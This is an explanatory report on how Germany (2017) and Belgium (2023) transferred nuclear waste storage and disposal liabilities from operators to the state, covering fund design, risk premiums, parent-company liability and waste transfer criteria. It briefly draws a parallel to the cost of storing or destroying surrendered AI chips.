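# Transferring end-of-life liabilities from plant operators to the state, and what it suggests for surrendered AI hardware

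## Why end-of-life costs outlast the companies that owe them

An end-of-life liability is the duty to pay for the work that remains after an asset stops earning. Mines and landfills create these liabilities, and those of nuclear power plants last unusually long. The operator has to dismantle the plant, manage the spent fuel and other radioactive waste, and eventually dispose of that waste permanently. Most of this spending comes after shutdown, when the plant no longer brings in revenue. In a liability transfer, the state takes over a defined part of the duty in return for payment. Germany and Belgium have both arranged such transfers with their nuclear operators in the past ten years.

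Most of the work of decommissioning nuclear reactors is still ahead. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Ensuring the Adequacy of Funding Arrangements for Decommissioning and Radioactive Waste Management* (2021), a study of twelve countries, reports that operators had shut down 192 reactors by April 2021 and had fully decommissioned 16 of them.

### Dismantling, storage and disposal

Dismantling means removing or cleaning everything radioactive at the plant until the site no longer needs regulatory control. Irrek (2019), in *Financing Nuclear Decommissioning*, puts this at 15 to 20 years if work starts soon after shutdown and nothing unforeseen happens. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency is more optimistic and writes that many projects take a decade or less. (Part of the trouble in comparing figures is the word "decommissioning", which Irrek uses for everything up to final disposal and the agency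 uses for taking the plant apart.)

Operators can also postpone dismantling by removing the fuel, keeping the plant sealed and letting the radioactivity decay for 20 to around 100 years. The period is 25 years in Spain, 60 in the United States and a century or more in the United Kingdom. Waiting makes the work less hazardous and lets the money set aside for it earn interest for longer. But the people who knew the plant will have retired by the time dismantling starts, and Irrek points out that the money also has more time to lose its value or disappear.

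The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2011/70/Euratom* (2011), the EU's main law on spent fuel and radioactive waste, defines storage as holding the material with the intention of retrieving it, and disposal as placing it in a facility without that intention. In the preamble, the Council calls storage, even long-term storage, an interim solution and not an alternative to disposal.

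Storage therefore lasts until a disposal site opens, and a store beside a plant may still be there decades after the plant has gone. Many countries do not plan to start loading a repository before the middle of the century, according to plans the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency reviewed in 2021. For a reactor in those countries that closed in 2020, that means at least thirty years of storage.

Disposing of the most dangerous waste usually means building a deep geological repository, a set of tunnels in stable rock far below ground. Building, filling and closing one takes several decades to a century or more. As of 2021, most of the agency's member countries had not settled on a site. The agency estimates that the money needed can differ by up to a factor of ten depending on the technology and timetable.

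Closing a disposal site may not end the bills either. Between 1967 and 1978, workers placed 125,787 drums and packages of low- and intermediate-level waste in Asse II, a German salt mine that served as a test repository. Groundwater now flows into the mine, and the plan is to retrieve the waste. Disposal fees came to about €8.25 million, while Irrek cites estimates of €4 billion to €6 billion for retrieval, roughly 500 to 700 times as much. Asse is a bad case, since mining law governed it instead of nuclear law and nobody had proved its long-term safety beforehand. Still, a waste producer that had paid its fees in full would have covered almost none of the cost of retrieval.

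### Provisions, funds and present value

A company that owes money this far ahead records the future cost in its accounts as a provision, but it need not hold that sum in cash. A utility can record a billion euros for waste disposal while the corresponding assets are tied up in gas plants and power lines. This works as long as the utility keeps earning, but if it goes bankrupt, the provision does not supply the money for disposal.

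A segregated fund gives more protection, because the money is kept apart from the operator's other assets and can be spent only on end-of-life costs. The degree of separation varies considerably. In France, the utility EDF holds the dedicated assets itself but may not use them for anything else. Finland has a state fund, though operators can borrow back up to 75% of their holdings if they provide security. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency doubts that ring-fencing assets in the accounts achieves much while the liability stays inside the same company. Once the reserved assets are about as large as the rest of the business, managers have a reason to invest them to keep the business solvent.

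Neither a provision nor a fund normally equals the full future bill. It equals the present value, the sum needed today to meet a future cost given an assumed rate of return. If the cost is C, the yearly return is r and the payment falls due in n years, then:

Present value = C / (1 + r)^n

The agency's example is a $10 billion bill due in 50 years and a fund that earns 3% a year. At that rate, money grows about 4.38-fold in 50 years, so the fund needs $2.28 billion today (the agency gives $2.2 billion). Investment returns have to supply the other three quarters. If the fund earns 2% instead, it grows to only about $6.1 billion, leaving a $3.9 billion shortfall decades after the plant stopped producing electricity.

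Operators usually build up the money year by year, so the fund can also fall short if an operator fails before making all its payments. In the agency's example, yearly payments of about $89 million for 50 years at 3% also reach $10 billion. If the operator pays on time for 30 years and then fails, the fund grows to only about $7.6 billion by the due date, even if the cost estimate and the rate of return are both right. A government that orders plants to close early can cause a similar shortfall, because electricity sales were supposed to fund the remaining payments.

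### Two European rules that pull apart

Article 4(3)(e) of the 2011 directive requires member states to base their nuclear waste policies on the polluter pays principle, under which those who generated the waste bear the cost of managing it. But Article 4(1) gives each member state ultimate responsibility for managing the spent fuel and radioactive waste generated on its territory.

While the operator is solvent, the two rules work together. The company pays, and the state supervises and makes sure the work is done. When the company fails, Article 4(3)(e) assigns the costs to a company that has no money. Article 4(1) still binds the state, and the waste needs guarding and cooling whatever the bankruptcy court decides. Article 4(1) covers management and doesn't mention payment, but in practice a state that must get the work done and has nobody left to charge will pay for it. The state can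 claim against what is left of the company, but taxpayers cover the bill in the meantime. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency treats the state as the party finally liable for waste costs when an operator goes bankrupt.

The Council of the European Union tried to prevent this. Article 7(5) requires member states to make licence holders maintain adequate financial resources for their safety duties, and Article 9 requires them to ensure that money is available when the national waste programme needs it. These provisions help, but deciding what is "adequate" depends on the kind of estimate that was badly wrong at Asse. In Switzerland, if one operator cannot pay, the other operators become collectively responsible, and the federal government may step in after them if parliament authorises it. This arrangement works better against the collapse of a single company than against a slump that hits every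 utility at once.

Such a slump is plausible because liberalised electricity markets have taken away the steady income that utilities had when most of these plants were built. In 2015 the owners of several Swedish reactors decided to stop running them because they were unprofitable. The agency writes that the risk of bankruptcy before the funds are complete is "not just a distant possibility". Irrek wants the polluter pays principle written into law wherever there are nuclear facilities, but concedes that no financing scheme can fully guarantee that polluters will pay, since the operators may no longer exist when problems appear.

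### What each side wants from a transfer

The operator wants a final figure, but its waste costs depend heavily on government decisions about where the repository goes, when it opens and what safety standard applies. Nuclear operators do not control the timing in any of the agency's member countries. The agency borrows the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which companies can price and insure because they know the probabilities, and uncertainty, which they have no good way to handle because no probabilities exist. Shareholders and lenders know that a utility with an open-ended waste bill carries a lot of this uncertainty.

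Engie, the French group whose subsidiary Electrabel operates Belgium's reactors, shows how much a company may value getting rid of its end-of-life liabilities. The European Commission's *State aid SA.106107 (2024/N)* (2024), which opened an EU review of the Belgian agreement, reports that Engie had planned since 2020 to leave nuclear power in Belgium. When the government asked it in 2022 to run two reactors for ten more years, Engie refused to consider this without a way to share the risks and a solution for the waste costs of all seven reactors. Under the 2023 agreement, which closed in 2025, Engie's side pays €15 billion and the state caps what the company owes for its waste.

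The state wants cash before an operator becomes insolvent. A claim on a utility in 2060 is worth something only if the utility still exists then, whereas creditors can't reach money that has already left the company. The argument in Germany, where falling wholesale electricity prices had caused the large energy companies severe losses, was that a certain sum now was better than a larger claim that might turn out to be worthless. In 2017 the operators paid €24.1 billion, and the state took over their liabilities for interim storage and final disposal.

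Irrek calls the German arrangement a severe violation of the polluter pays principle, because the operators owe nothing if costs exceed the payment. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that whoever controls a cost should be liable for it, and that governments control the cost of disposal. In its view, a transfer is consistent with the principle as long as the operators hand over all the money they have accrued, plus an extra payment for any likely shortfall. Whether a transfer is fair therefore depends on the size of the payment. If it is too low, Irrek is right and taxpayers have subsidised the utilities. If it is high enough, the operators have paid their share, and the state has taken on a risk that it was better able to limit.

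A transfer also creates moral hazard, a weaker incentive to limit a cost that someone else will bear. An operator that has paid a fixed sum but still runs reactors gains less from limiting the amount and toxicity of its waste, which depend on choices such as how long to leave fuel in the core. Article 4(3)(a) of the directive requires member states to keep waste to the minimum reasonably practicable, but a regulator has to enforce that, and the operator knows the plant better than the regulator does.

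Moral hazard remains even when the operator keeps the liability. A thinly funded company can already count on the state to step in, and a government that selects the repository while the utilities pay for it has little financial reason to turn down an expensive design. The agency warns that suppliers, who can see how much money a fund contains, may treat that sum as the minimum price for the job. It also suggests that moral hazard could be one reason dismantling and waste costs have risen faster than general inflation. The rise is weak evidence of moral hazard, since tighter safety rules would also push costs up.

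One remedy is to let whoever does the work keep any savings. The agency thinks this suits dismantling, where the end point is clear and American companies have begun to trade the liabilities among themselves. It suits disposal of the most dangerous waste much less well, because until someone specifies the repository, a company entitled to the leftover money would have good reason to fight over the specification. The agency therefore favours leaving dismantling with the operators and giving governments both the responsibility and the money for disposal.

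A similar problem could arise with AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Some proposed international agreements would gather these chips at monitored sites or destroy them. Stored chips would earn their former owners nothing, but someone would have to pay for the building, guards and inspectors for as long as the agreement lasted. Destroying the chips would be quicker, but it would also cost money, and other governments would want proof. No state has yet taken on these duties in return for a payment from the owners. If the owners paid annually instead, the funding would depend on AI companies staying solvent after giving up the hardware that earned their income.

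## Choosing which duties move to the state: Germany in 2017

Until 2017, Germany's nuclear operators had to pay all the end-of-life costs of their plants. They dismantled the plants and stored the waste on site. The federal government was responsible for building a repository but could charge the operators for it. The 2017 liability transfer made the federal government responsible for storage and disposal, while the operators still had to dismantle their plants and package the waste.

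### Doubts about the utilities' money

In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, the German parliament decided to end nuclear power by the end of 2022. According to the bill behind the later reform, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Neuordnung der Verantwortung in der kerntechnischen Entsorgung* (2016), fixed closing dates limited the amount of waste and made it easier to calculate. They also left the operators fewer years to earn the money for dealing with it, just as the growth of renewable energy and excess generating capacity were hurting their business.

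One worry was that the utilities' provisions might be too small. Another, which the law professor Markus Ludwigs explains in *Die Neuordnung der Verantwortung in der kerntechnischen Entsorgung* (2018), was that the parent companies might avoid paying. Most plants belonged to subsidiaries, and under German company law a subsidiary's creditors can normally claim only that subsidiary's assets. The parents covered the subsidiaries' losses under contracts they could terminate, and a parent's liability ended at most five years after it did so. The Swedish utility Vattenfall had ended such a contract in 2012. In November 2014 E.ON, one of Germany's largest utilities, announced that it would move its conventional power business, including the nuclear plants, into a new company, Uniper.

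*Atomrückstellungen für Stilllegung, Rückbau und Entsorgung* (Küchler, Meyer and Wronski, 2014), written for the environmental group BUND, criticised the utilities' provisions for decommissioning and waste disposal and proposed reforms to make the polluters pay. A law firm working for the economics ministry concluded in December 2014 that the public might have to bear some of the cost if an operator went bankrupt.

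The most influential review, which the press and politicians called a stress test, came from the auditors Warth & Klein Grant Thornton in October 2015. According to Ludwigs, the auditors had no objection to how the utilities had accounted for their provisions, which stood at €38.3 billion at the end of 2014, and found that the underlying estimates covered every step of the work. But they also calculated that the obligations could be worth between about €32.4 billion and €68.9 billion, depending on the interest rate and how fast nuclear costs rose. The provisions were near the bottom of that range. At the top, the companies would have needed about €30 billion more.

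### The commission and the law

A month after the review, the government drafted a law to make parent companies liable for all nuclear end-of-life costs until the repository closed. In October 2015 it had already set up a 19-member Commission to Review the Financing of the Nuclear Phase-out (KFK, from its German initials), chaired by the politicians Ole von Beust, Matthias Platzeck and Jürgen Trittin. The KFK had to work out how to secure the money for dismantling and waste in a way that left the companies able to meet their obligations in the long run, which ruled out bankrupting the utilities to collect it.

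The KFK agreed unanimously on its report, *Verantwortung und Sicherheit*, and presented it on 27 April 2016. It proposed a public fund that would free the companies from further liability. It rejected a private foundation that would also have freed them, and a public fund that would have left them liable for cost overruns. The utilities would pay in €23.3 billion, made up of the €17.2 billion they had set aside for storage and disposal and an extra charge of about 35%. They would keep the rest of their provisions, roughly €21 billion for dismantling and packaging, which was more than half of the €38.3 billion total.

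The cabinet accepted the proposal on 1 June 2016. The two governing groups in parliament introduced the bill together with the Greens, who were then in opposition. The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Neuordnung der Verantwortung in der kerntechnischen Entsorgung* (2017) is dated 27 January 2017, but the law could take effect only after the European Commission approved it under EU state aid rules, which it did on 16 June 2017.

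The law combines several statutes. One creates KENFO, the public foundation that invests the operators' payment and reimburses the federal government for waste costs. Others govern the transfer of duties to the state, keep parent companies liable for the duties operators kept, and require operators to disclose their provisions.

On 3 July 2017 the operators paid about €24.1 billion. This consisted of a base amount equal to the present value of the expected cost of the transferred duties, plus a 35.47% risk premium on that amount to compensate the state for bearing cost overruns.

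Only the base amount was compulsory. An operator that left out the risk premium would have kept a duty to top up the fund whenever the money looked likely to run short within ten years. It could end this duty by paying the premium by the end of 2022. All the operators paid the premium on the first day, and none used the option to pay in instalments.

### Why the line runs between dismantling and storage

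| Duty | Who did the work before 2017 | Who paid before 2017 | Who does the work now | Who pays now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismantling and packaging | Operators | Operators | Operators | Operators |
| Interim storage | Operators | Operators | Federal government | Federal government, from the operators' payment |
| Final disposal | Federal government | Operators | Federal government | Federal government, from the operators' payment |

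The main reason the Bundestag bill gives for this division is that whoever has the duty to do the work should also have to secure the money for it. According to the bill, this would make the work more efficient and limit future costs. The reason is a good one for disposal, because before 2017 the federal government made the decisions and the operators paid for them. A 2013 law restarted the search for a site at the operators' expense, although by one lawyer's count they had already spent €1.8 billion exploring the salt dome at Gorleben.

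Germany's decision to move storage to the state is better explained by the risk of delay than by a wish to keep the work and the money together. The operators already ran the stores and paid for them, so leaving storage with them would also have kept the two together. But the length and most of the cost of storage depend on how quickly the state builds the repository. The plan at the time was to choose a site by 2031 and seal the repository around 2080. If the operators had kept storage, they would have gone on paying for delays that only the government could prevent.

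Dismantling depends far less on the government. The operator holds the licence, employs the people who know the plant, and can save money by planning the work well. Dismantling also takes much less time. The Bundesregierung's *Bericht nach § 7 des Transparenzgesetzes* (2025), an annual report from the federal government to parliament, gives a usual estimate of 10 to 15 years, not counting the several years needed to get the first permit. The last three German plants closed on 15 April 2023, and the report charts the remaining spending up to 2045. A company can plan over such a period, and a regulator has some chance of judging whether the company will still be able to pay at the end.

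The reform also stops operators from postponing the work for decades, which several other countries allow. Operators that paid into the fund must start at once. The authorities can allow temporary exceptions only for parts of a plant, and only where radiation protection requires them. Starting promptly limits how long the state depends on the companies staying solvent.

### The package as the point of handover

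Operators also remained responsible for packaging, so the state takes over only once the waste is packaged. An operator that has paid a fixed sum would save money by handing over badly packed waste, or more waste than necessary. The statute limits this with transfer criteria, which an item must meet before financial responsibility for it passes to the state.

Spent fuel has to arrive in casks that meet the store's conditions, and the supervising authority has to confirm that they do. Waste that gives off little heat has to meet the criteria for Konrad, a former mine that the federal government is converting into a repository for low- and intermediate-level waste. The federal repository company has to confirm that each package meets them. Operators may not hand over material that is clean enough for the authorities to release from nuclear supervision. Without this rule, an operator could avoid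 cleaning and measuring slightly contaminated scrap by sending it to the repository at no extra cost.

The law fixes the Konrad rules as they stood when it took effect, except for a few steps that are possible only on delivery to the mine, such as removing free liquid. If the authorities later tighten the rules, the operators can still hand over packages that meet the old ones, and the state pays for any rework.

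The state's two new duties also begin at different times. The fund took on the duty to pay for disposal facilities as soon as an operator had paid the base amount, but the state takes on the duty to look after a given piece of waste only when the operator hands it over. An operator that still holds half of a dismantled reactor therefore has to deal with that half, even though it has paid for the disposal of the whole reactor.

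The state's storage company may accept waste in sealed containers before the waste meets the criteria, but the operator still has to package it properly. If the operator misses a deadline, the storage company can have the work done and bill the operator. The operator is liable for every expense caused by its waste not meeting the criteria.

### Who took over the stores and the repositories

The law required the government to assign storage to a private-law company wholly owned by the federal government. This is the BGZ (Gesellschaft für Zwischenlagerung), which passed into full federal ownership on 1 August 2017. Disposal went to another federal company, the BGE (Bundesgesellschaft für Endlagerung), which took on the role on 25 April 2017, according to the environment ministry's 2018 budget (BMU, 2018). The BGE searches for a site for the most dangerous waste, runs the Konrad project and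 looks after older sites such as Asse II. A federal office, BASE, supervises the site search and checks safety.

KENFO reimburses the environment ministry every year for the costs of all three bodies, but it does not cover all of the BGE's work. *A Scenario-Based Assessment of the German Nuclear Waste Fund KENFO's Long-Term Funding* (Awawda and Wimmers, 2024) notes that the fund does not pay for the clean-up of Asse II or of former East German sites. The reform therefore left out Asse II, Germany's worst disposal failure, which taxpayers were already paying for.

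GNS, a company owned by the utilities, had previously handled storage. Strahlentelex (2017), a newsletter critical of the nuclear industry, reports that the BGZ took on the entire GNS workforce and complains that the new company therefore offered only familiar views. GNS still exists, so the claim probably applies only to its storage staff. The complaint has some force, since a change of owner does little for independence if the same people make the same judgements. But the state was about to take charge of hundreds of casks and needed people who knew them.

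The operators had to hand over their stores free of charge. On 1 January 2019 the licences for the spent fuel stores passed to the BGZ. The law lists 13 plant sites and the central stores at Ahaus and Gorleben. If the Brunsbüttel store still had no licence by that date, the BGZ would join the licensing procedure. At Obrigheim, it would do so only if the operator could not move its fuel to the store at Neckarwestheim. Stores for less radioactive waste at 12 sites followed on 1 January 2020.

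The existing licences moved with the buildings, so the BGZ didn't have to apply for new ones. Regulators checked afterwards whether it had the staff and equipment to run the stores. The BGZ could also hire the former operator to run a store for a limited time. For spent fuel, the limit was five years after the neighbouring plant lost its right to produce electricity. The casks mostly stayed where they were. Spent fuel normally goes into the store beside the plant that used it, so a handover could mean moving a cask a few hundred metres, or only changing which company was responsible for it.

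### Why parent companies remain liable for dismantling

A partial transfer makes parent companies more tempted to abandon the remaining duties. After July 2017 the operating subsidiaries owned plants that had closed or soon would, and they still owed about €21 billion in work. A subsidiary like that is worth little to its parent. If the parent severed ties with it and it went bankrupt, the federal and regional governments would still have to get the plants dismantled. The state would then have taken on all the end-of-life liabilities but been paid for only some of them.

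The law on continued liability (Nachhaftungsgesetz) closes this route. It covers every company that holds at least half the shares or votes in an operator, or controls it in some other way. According to Ludwigs, such a company is liable for all the operator's present and future public payment duties for dismantling, closure and waste. It must also cover the authorities' costs if they have to do the work themselves.

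The parent company's liability works much like a guarantee. The authorities do not have to sue the operator first, but they can claim from the parent only in circumstances that resemble the legal grounds for insolvency. If an operator has several controlling companies, each is liable for the whole sum. The parent's liability continues even if the operator ceases to exist. It ends when the underlying duties end, at the latest when all the operator's waste is in the repository and the repository has closed.

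The law also reaches back to 1 June 2016, the day the cabinet accepted the KFK's proposal. A parent that sold or spun off its nuclear subsidiary after this date remains liable. Otherwise the utilities could have used the year between the proposal and the law to reorganise themselves. (E.ON kept its nuclear subsidiary, PreussenElektra, and still owned it in 2025.)

Some lawyers objected that the rule breaks with a long-standing principle of company law on mere suspicion and interferes with constitutional rights to property and free enterprise. Others replied that the burden was proportionate and that only ordinary law, which parliament can change, separates parent from subsidiary. The second view seems stronger for companies that had owned and profited from the plants for decades. The objection would carry more weight in the case of an investor that acquired half the shares in an operator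 late on.

Parent liability doesn't help if the whole group fails, and the money for dismantling is still a provision in the companies' accounts. Instead of requiring a segregated fund, the law requires operators to report every year what they have set aside for each task, when they expect to spend it and what liquid assets they will have by then. The Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA) checks the figures.

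In its eighth report, from 2025, the German government writes that the office had no objections to the provisions at the end of 2024 and found no sign that the operators would be unable to pay, particularly over the next three financial years. This is reassuring about the near future, but much of the spending comes later.

### The contract and the lawsuits

The utilities wanted a contract as well as a statute, because a later parliament could amend the statute. On 26 June 2017 they signed one with the federal government that permanently releases them from storage and disposal duties. In exchange, they agreed to pay, to withdraw their pending legal actions and to give up the right to bring new ones.

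The waiver also covers challenges to the 2017 law itself. This was valuable to the government, because a successful constitutional complaint against parent liability would have undone the part of the deal that secured the dismantling money. The waiver also meant that the courts never had to decide the lawyers' dispute in a case brought by the utilities that signed.

Ludwigs records one exception, which is that Vattenfall kept its claim against Germany over the nuclear phase-out. It had brought the claim in 2012 at the World Bank's arbitration centre in Washington (ICSID), which it could do as a foreign investor. The contract covered waste and did not end every dispute over the phase-out, so the federal government released Vattenfall from its waste liabilities while still facing this claim. It is hard to say how much this weakened the government's bargaining position.

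### Did the polluters pay?

Opponents saw the deal as releasing the companies that had caused the problem. The Left party's parliamentary group, Fraktion Die Linke, argued in a 2016 motion to the Bundestag's economic affairs committee (*Entschließungsantrag*) that operators had been fully liable for waste costs since commercial nuclear power began and should remain so. The group wrote in a later brochure that the state was relieving the profiteers and passing the waste and its cost on to citizens. Ludwigs cites academic critics who described the release as a clear violation of the polluter pays principle. A joint comment by two campaigning organisations, Umweltinstitut München and .ausgestrahlt (*Gemeinsame Stellungnahme im Rahmen der Verbändeanhörung*), starts from the same principle.

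The KFK answered that money in a public fund is safer than a claim on a weakened company. The bill went further and presented the reform as a way to secure the financing without passing the costs on to society.

This answer is a good argument for the fund, but it doesn't justify releasing the operators from further liability. The anti-nuclear group .ausgestrahlt (2015) had told the KFK that the operators should put assets equal to their provisions into a public fund and remain liable for cost increases. The state would then have had both the money and a claim on the operators. The 2017 law contained a version of this plan, since an operator that paid only the base amount would still have had a duty to top up the fund. The operators ended the state's claim by paying a risk premium of about €6.2 billion in total.

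The disagreement is therefore about whether the €6.2 billion premium was worth more than the right to ask the companies for more money later. Suppose the government had expected storage and disposal to cost €10 billion more than the base amount in present value. The premium would then have been the better choice only if the government expected to collect less than 62% of that extra €10 billion from the companies. If it expected an overrun of €5 billion, the premium would have been better even if the companies were certain to pay the full overrun.

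The critics have a good case that overruns are likely to be large, given how often nuclear projects exceed their estimates. In the costliest of the seven scenarios that Awawda and Wimmers modelled, the fund would need about €31 billion more today. That is an extreme case, but if the actual overrun comes close to it, the operators paid a low price for their release from liability.

The KFK's case depends on how weak the companies were. They look less fragile in hindsight than they did in 2015, since they paid €24.1 billion in cash on time and the federal government saw no sign in 2025 that they would fail to pay for dismantling. But a top-up claim would have had to stay collectible for most of a century, and eight years of solvency are weak evidence that a utility will still exist in 2080. The danger that parent companies would restructure to avoid paying is a weaker argument for the release,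 because the parent liability law alone could have dealt with it.

A fund can work without releasing operators from liability, as it does in Switzerland. According to Awawda and Wimmers, the Swiss operators' contributions change after a new cost study every five years. But Swiss reactors are still running, so their owners can make higher payments from electricity sales. German operators would have had to take the money from their other businesses long after their last reactor had closed.

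The European Commission's decision partly supports each side. The Commission asked whether a private investor would have accepted the same terms, and it classed the release as state aid because nobody knew what the waste would cost. This supports the critics' view that the companies received an advantage. But the Commission approved the aid, finding that the payment had been calculated soundly and that the distortion of competition was limited. Ludwigs doubts that the release was aid at all.

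The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's argument that whoever controls a cost should be liable for it justifies the release better than the utilities' weakness does. The release does not remove the risk that the repository will be late or expensive. The law bars the federal government from adding money to the fund and dissolves the fund once its assets are gone. After that, the federal government must still store and dispose of the waste, and taxpayers pay for whatever is left to do.

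## Defining what the state will accept: Belgium's cap on Engie's waste costs

German operators paid one sum for all their waste, so the federal government relies mainly on packaging rules to stop them from handing over more than they should. Belgium also wrote packaging rules, but it capped the quantity of waste that Engie's payment covers and set a charge for every unit above the cap.

### A waste agreement inside an electricity deal

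Under Belgium's phase-out law, the Doel 4 and Tihange 3 reactors had to close in 2025. In March 2022 the government decided it wanted both to run for ten more years. Its reasons, according to the Belgian State's *Framework Agreement* (2023) with Engie and Electrabel, included the war in Ukraine and the unexpected loss of several French reactors. In 2020 Engie had halted all studies on extending the lives of its reactors, and it made a solution for its waste costs a condition of resuming those studies.

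This put the Belgian government in a weaker position than the German one. Germany's utilities were closing their plants anyway and faced a draft law that would have made parent companies liable, whereas Belgium needed Engie to do something it did not want to do. The two sides negotiated the waste payment together with the removal of restrictions on some of Electrabel's assets and the terms for selling the reactors' electricity, which aim at a 7% return for the owners. Engie may have accepted a high waste payment in return for good electricity terms, or the reverse, so the waste terms are hard to judge on their own. The European Commission treated the whole package as a single intervention.

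The parties signed a non-binding letter of intent in July 2022 and agreed on the €15 billion figure on 29 June 2023. According to a committee record of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, the terms signed that day included the full technical document on the waste, which gave the characteristics each category had to meet. The framework agreement of 21 July 2023 restated the terms, with the waste rules in a schedule. Engie (2023) announced the final contracts on 13 December. The European Commission opened an investigation in July 2024, partly because it questioned how Belgium had arrived at the €15 billion, and approved the deal on 21 February 2025. According to Engie (2025), the deal closed on 14 March 2025 and the company made the first payment.

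That payment was for the more dangerous waste and came to €11.5 billion in December 2022 euros. The other €3.5 billion, for the least dangerous waste, fell due when the two reactors restarted, which Engie expected in November 2025. Engie has since announced that it reconnected Doel 4 to the grid on schedule. Both amounts grow by 3% a year from the end of 2022, so the first was worth about €12.3 billion at closing and the second about €3.8 billion in November 2025, before deducting any of the same costs that Engie's side had paid in the meantime.

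In June 2023, Engie (2023) expected the agreement to cost it about €4.5 billion before tax, on top of what it had already set aside. In return, it would no longer face the official reviews every three years that could raise its waste provisions.

### A payment for a fixed quantity of waste

Before the deal, Belgian operators paid a fee for each package of waste they delivered to NIRAS/ONDRAF, the national radioactive waste agency. They remained liable for decades after the agency accepted the waste, and it could ask them for more money if the agency's costs turned out higher. Engie wanted to avoid these later charges.

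The new system divides the waste into three categories, each with its own payment and volume credit (the quantity of waste that the payment covers).

| Category | Type of waste | Planned disposal | Payment (2022 money) | Unit of the volume credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Short-lived, low or intermediate radioactivity | Surface facility at Dessel | €3.5 billion | Cubic metres |
| B | Long-lived, low or intermediate radioactivity | Deep repository, no site chosen | €1 billion | Equivalent volume credits |
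| C | High radioactivity, including spent fuel | Deep repository, no site chosen | €10.5 billion | Metres of repository tunnel |

Measuring spent fuel in metres of tunnel makes sense because packages of the same volume can need different lengths of tunnel, which a limit in cubic metres would not reflect. Fuel that gives off more heat generally has to be placed further from other packages, and the extra tunnel costs money to dig.

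The credits come from an inventory of the waste the seven reactors would have produced if none had received the ten-year extension. Under the July 2023 terms, Engie's credit for category C waste and spent fuel was 15,575 metres of tunnel. Its credit for category A waste was about 99,000 cubic metres of packages, plus a separate allowance for lower-quality packages. The final quantities may differ from these. Parliament wrote the final fees into the Phoenix Law, which put the deal into effect.

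Each package that Electrabel hands over uses up some of the credit for its category. Electrabel can use leftover credit from one type of package for another type in the same category, but it cannot use leftover category A credit to cover spent fuel. If the inventory was too high, the state keeps the whole payment, so Engie bears the risk of having paid for more waste than it has. If the waste covered by the credit costs more than €15 billion to manage, the state bears the extra cost.

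### When a package qualifies

A waste package counts as transferred only when it meets the transfer criteria for its type. Until then, the operator remains liable for it and pays for any work needed to meet the criteria. Electrabel usually has to condition the waste first, which means processing and packing it so that it is safe to handle, transport and store.

The criteria are largely about chemistry. For category A, the schedule covers chlorides, sulphates, cellulose and reactions that can make concrete swell and crack. These matter because the surface facility relies on concrete to keep the waste in place for centuries. Many criteria have a strict version and a relaxed one for waste that cannot easily meet the strict one.

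Electrabel may hand over packages that meet only the relaxed versions, but they use up more credit. The Belgian State and Electrabel sorted future 400-litre drums into four groups, according to the extra work the state might have to do before it could dispose of them:

| Group | Disposal credit used per drum | Extra credit used for lower quality | Total compared with the best group |
|---|---|---|---|
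| H1 (strict criteria, with a few exceptions) | 1.28 m³ | 0 | 1.0 |
| H2 | 1.28 m³ | 0.29 m³-equivalent | 1.2 |
| H3 | 1.28 m³ | 1.22 m³-equivalent | 2.0 |
| H4 (highest risk) | 1.28 m³ | 8.05 m³-equivalent | 7.3 |

A 400-litre drum uses 1.28 cubic metres because four drums go into a concrete block of 5.12 cubic metres. A drum in the worst group uses about seven times as much credit as one in the best group, though it takes up no more room. The negotiators expected H4 drums, which include some used resins and incinerator ash, to make up about 3.5% of the physical volume of future category A waste, but those drums account for about 77% of the allowance for lower quality.

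This is a better incentive than a pass-or-fail test. With a single threshold, an operator has no reason to improve a package that already passes, and it may be left with waste that nobody can make compliant. Under this scheme, moving a drum from H4 to H3 saves almost seven cubic metres of credit. Electrabel's allowances for disposal space and quality are separate, so it cannot use spare space to cover poor quality, and it gains nothing by making fewer but worse packages once the quality allowance runs out.

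The system does much less for waste that already existed. In the July 2023 terms, the state agreed to take almost 40,000 cubic metres of older category A packages, about 40% of the category's physical volume, in whatever condition they were in, provided that Electrabel handed over all the information it had about them. The state had a practical reason to agree, because much of the waste was already stored at Belgoprocess, the waste-processing company at Dessel, and repacking it would have been expensive. The European Commission records that Electrabel must meet a "strict set" of criteria, but this describes the future packages much better than the old ones.

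#### Criteria that do not change with the repository

The transfer criteria are separate from the acceptance criteria, which the waste agency uses to decide what may go into its facilities. If the agency tightens its acceptance criteria in 2040, Electrabel can still hand over packages that meet the agreed transfer criteria, and the state pays any extra cost. The state also committed to changing the law governing the agency if the two sets of criteria conflicted.

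The classification of a package is also final. If the state later finds that a category A package has to go into the deep repository, the package still counts against Electrabel's credit for category A, and Electrabel owes nothing more.

Without these rules, the cap would give Engie little protection. The waste agency belongs to the state, so the state could have taken the €15 billion and then passed some of the costs back to Engie by raising its standards. Germany froze the Konrad rules for much the same reason, but it had already chosen the repository site, while Belgium had to agree on criteria for spent fuel without having chosen one. The Belgian state therefore has more reason to expect that some of its packages will need further work.

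Some of the criteria depend on the state. For one type of large concrete package, the state must make approved containers available and supply an approved mortar recipe by January 2028. Electrabel may buy containers elsewhere, but then it must prove that they comply and pay if they do not.

#### Waste that does not fit the criteria

Negotiators could not foresee every kind of waste that dismantling seven reactors would produce. When Electrabel finds a type not in the inventory, it must first check whether the waste can reasonably meet one of the existing sets of criteria. If it cannot, the two sides try to agree on new criteria and on how much credit the waste will use.

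Electrabel can also ask for new criteria if a technical or regulatory obstacle makes the old ones impossible to meet. The obstacle must be one that a careful operator would not have known about when the parties agreed the criteria, and that Electrabel cannot reasonably overcome. It also must not result from a breach of law or contract by Engie's side.

If the two sides cannot agree, a panel of three decides. The state or its waste agency appoints one expert, Electrabel appoints another, and a president has the casting vote. The panel may change only the criterion that Electrabel cannot meet, unless both sides allow it to do more. Its decision is binding, so neither side can block a transfer indefinitely. But Electrabel knows far more about its waste than the state does, so the panel depends heavily on Electrabel's duty to hand over all the relevant information.

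### Hidden defects and the five-year limit

Some defects appear only years after a waste package is sealed, and Belgian operators had to guarantee their conditioning against defects that nobody could have detected at the time. Under the July 2023 terms, the state takes over this guarantee when a package is transferred, except for defects that it can show arose because the package did not meet the criteria.

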